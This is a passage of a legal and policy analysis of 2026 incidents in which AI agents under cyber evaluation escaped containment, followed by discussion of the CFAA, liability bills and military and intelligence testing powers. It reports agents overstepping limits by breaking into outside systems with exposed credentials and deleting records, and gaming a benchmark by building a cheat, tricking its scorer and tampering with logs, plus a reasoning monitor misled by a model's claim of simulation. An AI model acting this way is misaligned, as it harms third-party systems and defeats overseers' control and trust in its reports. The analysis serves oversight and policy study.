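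Unsolved tasks were another warning sign. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board, according to OpenAI. The models also became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. An approver who knew this might have removed the suspect tasks or reduced the limit on effort, though the measurement would have been somewhat less informative.

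No approver can check for a containment flaw that nobody has discovered, and OpenAI was in that position when agents first took over Artifactory in June. That excuse was weaker by 7 July. OpenAI did not know about the next flaw, but it knew that its agents had just used a previously unknown one to take control of Artifactory, and it restarted the tests with Artifactory still connecting them to the outside. A cautious approver would probably have kept the most dangerous tests off until there was a second barrier. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the repairs staff made on 5 and 6 July would have been a respectable response to many ordinary security incidents.

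Monitoring can limit the damage when containment fails. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. Live monitors that could block the model's actions did better.

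Deliberate decisions can also be poor ones. AISI chose to give its agents internet access in its tests of 25 to 28 July, which it ran with cyber classifiers off. It counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its report, as quoted by Willison. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident four days before those tests began, which should have prompted a review of any plan that combined weak safeguards with internet access.

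Approval rules that cover only evaluations would also leave a gap, because a model could enter someone else's network during training. Some of the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May were in training, where developers set a model large numbers of tasks and reward success. They searched Hugging Face for missing files and used login details that other people had exposed. In an October statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer described new monitoring that lets staff intervene and stop training if a model goes online in ways it should not.

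### Did the models go rogue?

Some press reports called the agents "rogue". Irregular blamed the way people had set up the tests, as Anthropic did at first. In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends.

There is good evidence for this view. Claude's instructions were to break into a company, which they wrongly described as offline. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added hints that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead significantly less often. OpenAI's later tests also support this view. Its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT product's standard instructions and software, which the testers had previously left out.

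But a bad set-up cannot explain all of it. In September Anthropic partly withdrew its earlier reading, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly. In a simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not apply to real networks, because the models said, correctly, that they thought they were in a simulation.

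A model that stops an attack once may not stop the next time. Anthropic's research model originally ended its attack after identifying the target as real, but it kept going in most of these reruns. Google's assurance that Gemini stopped in all three cases would be more convincing if repeated trials supported it.

The case against the OpenAI models is stronger because they broke through a barrier instead of using access that was already open. METR and Redwood Research found in August that, within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unauthorised exchanges. These findings are hard to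 reconcile with Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

The models behaved badly by ignoring the interests of anyone in the way of a solution, but the evidence does not support calling them "rogue" if that means pursuing aims of their own. The OpenAI agents were trying to get answers to a test that OpenAI had set, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

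Under either reading, the person approving a test cannot count a model's good behaviour as one of the barriers. A model's tendency to cheat or explain away warning signs is a reason for stricter containment, but people still choose the containment. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that got out of the laboratory, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access.

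## Whose consent does computer crime law require?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Nobody has shown that a person at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's systems, which is the main obstacle to the charges Schneier asks about. The law is much clearer about planned tests. A private tester who deliberately sends a model into somebody else's computer needs permission from whoever controls that computer, and neither the model's developer nor a civilian testing agency can give that permission.

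### What the Act prohibits

The basic hacking offence is section 1030(a)(2) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every computer on the internet and many outside the United States. The offence does not require any damage. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor might argue that a developer testing a model it plans to sell is acting for commercial advantage.

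Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Deleting a company's records, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of Anthropic's incidents, would count as damage. Only copying them probably would not, though it could still fall under section 1030(a)(2). A first offence under section 1030(a)(5)(B) carries a maximum of five years in prison if, for example, the losses reach $5,000 within a year, the damage affects ten or more protected computers, or the intrusion threatens public safety.

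Victims can sue under section 1030(g), usually by showing a violation of the Act and at least $5,000 in losses over a year. Losses include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. A company whose staff spent a week investigating could therefore have a claim even if the intruder destroyed nothing. Google's assurance that Gemini did no harm would not necessarily defeat such a claim. But victims have only two years to sue, and they cannot sue under this section for the negligent design of software.

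### Who can give permission

The Act does not define "authorisation", so courts have had to interpret it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that the Act works best for data behind a technical "gate" such as a login. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has held that collecting public data from a website is not access without authorisation. Under these rulings, a model can probably read a company's public web pages without consent, but it needs consent to guess an employee's password.

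The person or organisation that controls access to a computer can authorise others to use it. In a company, this means someone with the power to commit the company, which an engineer may not have. Written consent also protects the tester. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. A signed list of permitted machines makes that hard to prove for any machine on the list.

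A developer or civilian agency can approve a test, but it cannot authorise access to a target it does not control. If CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, asked a private firm to test a model against a hospital's systems, the hospital could refuse, and the firm would be breaking in if it went ahead. The Act has an exception for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but CAISI is neither.

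Approval of a test can still matter in court as evidence of what the tester knew. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the reduced safeguards. They think a documented analysis can be an effective defence against an accusation of recklessness. The same record could hurt a company if it showed that the approver knew about an open internet connection and approved the test anyway.

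### Closed ranges and laboratory equipment

On a closed range (setting A), the tester controls every machine, so there is no unauthorised access. But if a model reaches a real company's systems through a connection nobody noticed, that company has not consented, even if the tester calls the exercise a simulation.

A tester who owns a phone can also let a model attack it in a laboratory (setting B). The CFAA does not require the manufacturer's agreement, though a software licence might restrict the test as a matter of contract. However, the manufacturer owns the phone's update servers. If the phone contacts them during a test, the model has a route to them, so the tester should normally block the connection.

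Making a product does not give a company permanent permission to access it, either. Cohen and colleagues describe *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner complained that a remote software update from the manufacturer had caused unintended damage. A federal court found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, but it suggests that a developer should not treat a customer's device as its own test equipment.

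### Working networks and shared clouds

In setting C, the organisation's consent covers the systems it controls, within the limits it sets. A university can let a model attack its servers, but it probably cannot consent to an attack on a student's own laptop connected to its network. A model that enters a forbidden database on a permitted server may exceed its authorised access.

Cloud services complicate ownership. Suppose a retailer keeps its customer database on virtual machines, which are rented shares of a cloud host's physical computers. The retailer controls its own accounts and data. The host controls the hardware, the management systems and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's. The retailer can authorise a tester to attack its database, subject to the host's rules on testing, but it cannot authorise the tester to break into the host's systems or another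 customer's. A model trying any route to its goal may cross that boundary, which is a good reason to get the host's agreement too.

Courts have not settled whether a customer's permission is enough when the host objects. In March 2026, a federal district court stopped the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping agent into Amazon customers' accounts, although the customers had agreed. According to JOLT Digest, the court distinguished sharply between a user's consent and a platform's authorisation. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in August, but it did so on the separate question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. An evaluator would be unwise to treat that decision as a ruling that the customer's consent is enough.

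In setting D, the case under section 1030(a)(2) is straightforward if a tester deliberately sends a model into a company's network and the model obtains information. A prosecutor might decide not to bring charges because the tester wanted to make AI safer, but that motive does not authorise the access. The legal dispute is about agents that enter such a network without being told to.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents

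Amazon's case concerned Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asked the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it took screenshots of the customer's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store.

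The Ninth Circuit ruled on 4 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On these facts, the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent.

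This ruling may not protect AI developers that test agents on their own servers. In those tests, the developer's staff set the task, not a customer, and the developer's machines send the traffic. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a court might find that a company itself accessed a website if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the website's. The judges also confined their ruling to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon and left other kinds of claim open.

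If an agent is only a tool, a developer cannot blame the model for a CFAA violation. A court has to look for a responsible person or company, and Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that the challenge is deciding which one. When an outside firm builds the test environment and a developer supplies the model, either or both could be responsible.

The judges did not have to decide what anyone intends when an agent chooses its own target. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, says questions about AI "intent" were irrelevant to the outcome. Amazon's customers had sent the Assistant to Amazon, but nobody is known to have sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

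### Can a company intend what its agent does?

Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Former officials disagree about how far existing law applies. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for these incidents. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*.

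Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for holding OpenAI responsible at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts, and said the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes part of what is in dispute. An employee can form an intention that the law may attribute to the employer. The Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as a tool, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that a person had the intention.

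The user's instructions matter a lot. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird expects a straightforward case if a user tells an agent to break into a particular company. If the user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether unauthorised access was foreseeable. The firm thinks criminal intent is hardest to prove when an agent has permission to look for flaws in a defined environment and then enters someone else's system. But it says ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis. An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards has already disabled safety controls, even if they had a good scientific reason.

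Cohen and colleagues argue that section 1030(a)(5)(B) could cover a company that sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk. The weakness of this theory is that "recklessly" describes how the person causes damage, and the section still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally. Evidence that a company was careless about containment may therefore prove recklessness without proving intentional access.

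The conviction of Robert Morris, whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988, is only partly useful to prosecutors as a precedent. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 although the worm had spread without further direction from him, so letting software run unattended is not in itself a defence. But Morris wrote the worm to copy itself onto other people's machines, while the AI companies say they meant to keep their models contained. Intent to enter a computer is harder to prove against someone who tried to prevent the entry, even if the attempt was poor.

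Repeated incidents make ignorance less believable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know what its agents might do. Courts also recognise "willful blindness", where a defendant consciously avoids confirming facts that would show the conduct is unlawful. Forgetting to check an internet connection is not normally willful blindness, but deciding not to check after several public incidents with the same cause comes closer to it.

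OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July shows how hard the line is to draw. A prosecutor could argue that staff knew containment might fail again because they had just seen agents take over Artifactory. OpenAI could reply that an attack on its own server did not show that agents would enter another company's systems. On the public evidence, the restart looks more like poor judgement than intentional access.

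### What the government has said

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. The order does not extend the CFAA, so prosecutors must still prove that the access was illegal, which is the point in dispute when an agent escapes.

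FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models with the intent to commit a crime. He also said that the government could not punish people for lawfully building something that a criminal then altered. Neither remark quite covers a developer whose own model escapes during a test, but his emphasis on criminal purpose suggests that such developers are not his priority. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone connected with AI who broke criminal law.

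Speaking about liability more generally, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. Together, these statements suggest that a developer whose model escapes by accident is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. Techdirt quotes a TechCrunch suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to charge a Chinese developer. That is speculation, but prosecutors do have wide discretion over whom to charge.

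### Negligence and product liability

A victim who cannot prove intentional access may still have a claim under state law. In a negligence case, the victim argues that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. A developer might answer that nobody could have predicted the series of flaws its agent would exploit. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not excuse developers merely because the route to the harm was new or obscure. But the article is about personal injury, while most victims so far have suffered intrusions and clean-up costs. American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

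Alston & Bird explains that, under a recent California law, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot avoid civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the claim.

Product liability would let a victim focus on a defect in the model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argues that AI developers should meet the same standard as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He and Senator Dick Durbin have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products for such claims (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). An unreleased research model does not fit this category well, because product liability usually concerns goods that a company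 has put on the market, and Hugging Face was not a customer for the model that attacked it.

Some lawyers would go further. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* proposes treating these tests as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make a company pay for harm even if it took care. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider, among other things, how likely and serious the harm is, how common the activity is, what value it has for the community, and whether reasonable care could remove the risk. The last factor weakens the proposal, because simple checks would probably have prevented several of the 2026 incidents. The argument is stronger for the most capable models, which can break through barriers that a careful tester thought were sound.

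### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed changing the law to deal with the problem of intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

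Under the bill, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knowingly ran the agent, but not that anyone chose the victim. Evaluators could hardly deny having reason to know that a model might hack, since that is what they are testing, so a developer's case would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. It would help if the bill made clear that strong containment can satisfy the safeguard requirement when a test needs the model's refusals switched off. Otherwise it could discourage useful, well-contained tests.

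Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced the bill. Its prospects looked uncertain then. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

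### What the good-faith research policy protects

Security researchers already have some protection from federal prosecution. In May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Under the definition reprinted in Legal News, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer.

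Irregular's searches for new flaws in real products resemble this kind of work, since the firm reports what it finds to the manufacturers. An evaluation that sends a model into a working network resembles it less, because its main purpose is to measure the model, and the network's owner may learn nothing unless the tester chooses to tell them. A tester who has weakened the model's safeguards and cannot reliably stop it would also struggle to show that the test was designed to avoid harm.

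The policy is an even less certain guide to accidents. It is written for researchers who choose to access a computer and have a reason to, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have had a reason for accessing Hugging Face's computers. Prosecutors might decline such a case for lack of intent without considering whether it was good-faith research.

Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also leaves researchers open to private lawsuits under the CFAA and gives them no firm assurance. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, and the Justice Department can revise it without asking Congress.

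### Should evaluators have a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet set conditions. A modest version would write the 2022 policy into law and extend it to civil claims. A broader version would protect an evaluator whose model accidentally reached an outsider's system, if the evaluator had isolated the test, monitored it live and reported the incident promptly.

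One argument in favour is that evaluators would know in advance what the law requires. A large developer can afford lawyers to interpret an old statute, but a small research group might abandon a useful test instead. Clear conditions could also raise standards, because a firm would lose its protection if it skipped the checks.

Protection might also encourage disclosure. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its old records, and a company that feared prosecution might decide not to look. Chris Painter, METR's president, has urged companies and the government to share more about incidents so that others can learn from them, but lawyers for an unprotected company may advise it to publish as little as possible.

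The main objection is that a safe harbour could leave innocent companies to bear the losses from other people's experiments. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test and gained nothing from the risk. Hawley argues that liability would make developers take more care over how they build and train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Removing liability would weaken that incentive just as the models become more capable.

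Legal protection might also attract reckless firms. One expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) expected that, if private companies were allowed to strike back at hackers, the ones that did so would be reckless and have few lawyers. A safe harbour for evaluators would be much narrower, but a careless firm could still describe an attack as an evaluation, especially if the conditions were vague.

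Broad protection is also less necessary than it may seem, because evaluators can do most of their work without touching anyone else's systems. The strongest case is for a limited rule that protects a careful tester from criminal charges after a genuine accident but lets the victim recover its costs. The rule would not allow deliberate testing of a company without its consent.

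## When may military and intelligence agencies test a model against real targets?

The CFAA's ban on unauthorised access has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and Congress has separately affirmed the military's power to operate in foreign networks. Setting E, an attack on a foreign target without its owner's consent, depends on these powers. But the law grants them for particular purposes, such as collecting intelligence or defending the country, and measuring an AI model is not among them. An agency can learn about a model during an operation it already has a lawful reason to carry out, but it would find it much harder to justify an intrusion made only to test the model.

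Agencies may already face this question. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, as a step towards using their models on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

### The exception in section 1030(f)

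Section 1030(f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies from the CFAA. The exemption lifts a criminal prohibition, but because the activity must be "lawfully authorized", the agency still needs authority to access the computer from another source, such as another statute, a presidential order or a judge's warrant. Section 1030(f) would not protect an NSA employee who tried out a model on a randomly chosen company.

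The exception covers the NSA and the FBI but does not mention the armed forces. Cyber Command is a military command, so it would more naturally rely on its military powers. Congress has affirmed those powers, so it almost certainly did not mean to leave the people who use them open to prosecution.

Courts have had little chance to define the exception's limits. Law enforcement agencies have usually obtained court orders or worked with foreign partners when they disrupted criminal networks, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026). No court has directly decided whether the exception protects a private company working for the government, so an AI developer helping an agency with a live test should not assume that it shares the agency's protection.

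### Military operations under Title 10

In Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, section 394 (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*) sets separate rules for preparing cyber operations and conducting them. The defence secretary must "develop, prepare, and coordinate" operations and make the forces ready for them. Testing a model on a cyber range, or on the military's own equipment, falls easily within that duty. The secretary may conduct operations only "when appropriately authorized", and only to defend the United States and its allies. Section 394 does not itself authorise any specific operation, so a commander still needs an order.

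Operations can take place outside any armed conflict. Section 394 lists several purposes for them, including deterrence, counterterrorism and "preparation of the environment", which means groundwork such as gaining access to an adversary's network in case of a later conflict. This last purpose would be the easiest to stretch to cover a model test. It applies if Cyber Command needs access to a particular network and uses a model to get it, but not if it chooses the network only because it would make a good test.

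Other laws follow the same pattern. A law for the 2012 budget year affirmed that the defence department may conduct offensive cyber operations when the President directs it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The operations must follow the rules that apply to physical weapons, including the law of armed conflict. A 2018 law dealt with active defence against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a lawmakers' letter published by WisPolitics. Congress later added powers to respond to continuing foreign attacks on critical infrastructure and to act against Mexican criminal organisations. Each time, Congress identified an adversary or a threat. None of these laws gives permission to test software on a foreign network.

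### Who gives the order

The President can order a military cyber operation. The defence secretary can also approve some operations under National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified policy that President Trump adopted in 2018. It replaced a process in which several departments reviewed proposals. John Bolton, then national security adviser, described that process as "frozen solid".

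Most of what the public knows about NSPM-13 comes from officials. In 2020 Paul Ney, the defence department's general counsel, said it allowed the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The secretary could act without asking the White House to approve each operation. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to MeriTalk. Jim Langevin, a lawmaker who read it, said it had made him more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

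The Biden administration prepared a revision in 2022 that would let other agencies object to an operation through a documented dispute process. Press reports summarised by PubKGroup described a related agreement to give the State Department more say over whether to warn a country before US operators entered its networks. Cooper and Chertoff refer to "successor policies" to NSPM-13, so today's rules may differ from those of 2018.

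Nothing public shows whether the delegation depends on the tools operators use. If it doesn't, a unit could use an AI agent for an operation that the secretary approved on the assumption that people would carry it out. The secretary's judgement of the risk would then no longer match the operation. The term "time-sensitive" also rarely fits an evaluation, because a chance to disrupt an attack may pass within hours, but a model test can nearly always wait for a fuller review.

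### What Congress learns

Congress does not approve individual military cyber operations, but it learns about some of them afterwards. Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" operation. This means an operation by the armed forces meant to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including its proxy forces, with which the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also be rated medium or high on at least one listed factor, unless the secretary chooses to report it anyway. The factors include collateral effects, the likelihood of political retaliation and the likelihood that the target will notice an operation meant to stay hidden.

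An AI agent makes all of these harder to estimate. Planners can study what a fixed piece of malware does, but an agent decides what to do after it arrives. A cautious planner would give an untested model higher ratings, making notice to Congress more likely, while an optimistic planner might give it the same ratings as an experienced human team.

The 48-hour rule might not cover some tests. A model that entered a network, showed it could reach a file and left might have no "cyber effect". An attack on an ordinary criminal gang would also fall outside the definition, unless the gang was a state's proxy or the government had designated it a terrorist organisation. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 does not change the oversight of some preparatory operations in cyberspace. The committees would still receive the quarterly briefings that section 394 requires, but these come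 too late to stop a badly planned test.

Section 396 requires the secretary to send the committees a quarterly summary of the military's legal reviews of any cyber capability intended as a weapon, and to notify them within 48 hours when the forces use an approved one. The reviews assess whether the capability is lawful under international law. This is manageable for a tool with known effects, but a frontier model can write new exploits during an operation, so a reviewer would have to decide whether to examine the model, the software around it or each exploit it produces. Reviewing every exploit would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, but reviewing the model only once would reveal little about what it might do to a given target.

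Neither rule applies to a training exercise if every country where the effects are meant to occur has consented. This is only an exemption from notice, but it suggests a useful alternative, in which an allied military could agree to defend one of its own working networks against the model. The exercise would involve experienced defenders and real equipment, and the two governments would have agreed in advance on whom to contact if it went wrong. It would belong in setting C.

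### Intelligence activities under Title 50

Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence agencies. The NSA's ordinary work includes secretly collecting foreign communications, which it does under standing rules set by the President and the defence secretary, without the President approving each intrusion. Congress's intelligence committees oversee this work, and agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of it.

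Covert action also requires a written finding by the President. 50 U.S.C. 3093 defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The President must find that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies that will take part, and it cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The President normally has to report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In an emergency, the President can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

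The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Section 394 of Title 10 classifies secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities. So the CIA might need a presidential finding to secretly disable a foreign propaganda server, while Cyber Command could do so with the defence secretary's approval.

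An intrusion made only to measure a model is probably not covert action, which requires a presidential finding, because it is not meant to influence anything abroad. The agency would still have to identify a lawful intelligence purpose, and whether the model can carry out the intrusion is information about an American product, not about a foreign power.

### One officer, two sets of powers

Since the government created Cyber Command in 2010, its commander has also led the NSA. General Paul Nakasone, for example, held both posts when he testified to the Senate in March 2022. This arrangement helps when the NSA has quiet access to a network that Cyber Command wants to disrupt, because a joint leader can decide whether the disruption is worth losing the intelligence.

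Testing a model against a real target makes it harder to tell which law applies, because intelligence collection and military operations use much the same techniques. An operator who breaks into a server to read email is collecting intelligence. If the operator then deletes the email to hinder an enemy unit, the work has probably become a military operation, with a different chain of approval and different committees to inform. A human team can stop at that point and ask its lawyers. An AI agent might delete the email as one more step towards its goal, or disable the server's logs to avoid detection, without recognising that this changes the nature of the operation.

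Testing adds a third purpose to the two that the joint leader already has to keep separate. A model might enter a foreign network under the NSA's collection powers even though the people who proposed the operation mostly wanted to compare the model with last year's. The approval should therefore record the purpose and the legal power before the model starts, and the model should have only the tools that these permit, so that a model approved only to collect data cannot delete it.

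### Is measuring a model a lawful purpose?

Suppose an agency wants to compare two models and chooses a foreign telephone company because its network is large and well defended. The company has no intelligence value, and the agency plans to discard any data the models copy. The evaluation has no operational aim. It defends nobody and produces no foreign intelligence, so it is hard to fit under either title.

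The agency's lawyers could make two arguments for such a test, but both would also let an agency enter any foreign network it liked, since any intrusion teaches the intruder something about intrusions. The first is that section 394 directs the defence secretary to develop cyber operations and make forces ready, and nobody can be fully ready to use a weapon that has never been used against a real opponent. The lawyers might also call the test "protective" under section 1030(f), because its results could help Americans defend themselves against similar models. The military can also prepare on ranges and its own equipment, and could ask an ally for help.

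Now suppose the agency already has approval to collect intelligence from a hostile state's missile programme. It uses a model for part of the work that human operators would otherwise do, and keeps detailed logs of the model's performance. The operation has an ordinary intelligence purpose, and the evaluation is a by-product. To distinguish the two cases, an approver can ask whether the agency would carry out the operation with human operators if the model did not exist. If so, the operation can rely on its existing legal basis.

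In the second case, it is easier to make the test lawful than to make it informative. It has the usual drawbacks of a live test, and the agency's operators will also step in if the model gets into trouble, because the intelligence matters more to them than the model's score. The results may help the agency decide whether to use the model again on similar targets, but they would be a poor basis for comparing models or judging whether one is safe to release.

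| What the agency does | Legal power | Who approves | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a model on its own range | Ordinary duty to prepare | The agency's leadership | No special notice |
| Enters a foreign network only to measure a model | None that is clear | No official clearly can | Unclear |
| Collects foreign intelligence and logs the model's performance | Title 50 | Agency officials under standing rules | Intelligence committees, as part of regular oversight |
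| Conducts a military operation and logs the model's performance | Title 10 | The President, or the defence secretary under delegated power | Defence committees, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive |
| Takes covert action with a model | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | The President, in a written finding | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand |

A test under any row of the table also needs approval from someone who has assessed the model's risks, because the official who approves the operation may know the target very well but know little about the model. None of these powers gives general permission to attack Americans. If the NSA wants to test a model on a US bank's network, it would be sensible to ask the bank for permission.

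### Private firms and foreign criminals

In August 2026 President Trump opened another route, which uses law enforcement powers. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the National Coordination Center, a federal body, to set up a programme in which vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies may carry out surveillance operations, which collect information from a system without its owner's permission, and effects operations, which disrupt or destroy systems and data.

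Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. Each can approve operations by their own department after coordinating with the other. The memorandum describes the work as part of federal law enforcement's lawful operations. Mondaq's *Cyber Offensive* points out that this wording closely mirrors section 1030(f). If an operation might affect Americans' legal rights, the Justice Department must make sure the company has any warrant it needs.

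The targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. A group does not qualify if it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. However, the programme will assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some of its orders from a foreign intelligence service could therefore qualify.

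The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else could approve such an operation. If a company finds that it has exceeded its approval, for example by entering a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit what it keeps and report immediately.

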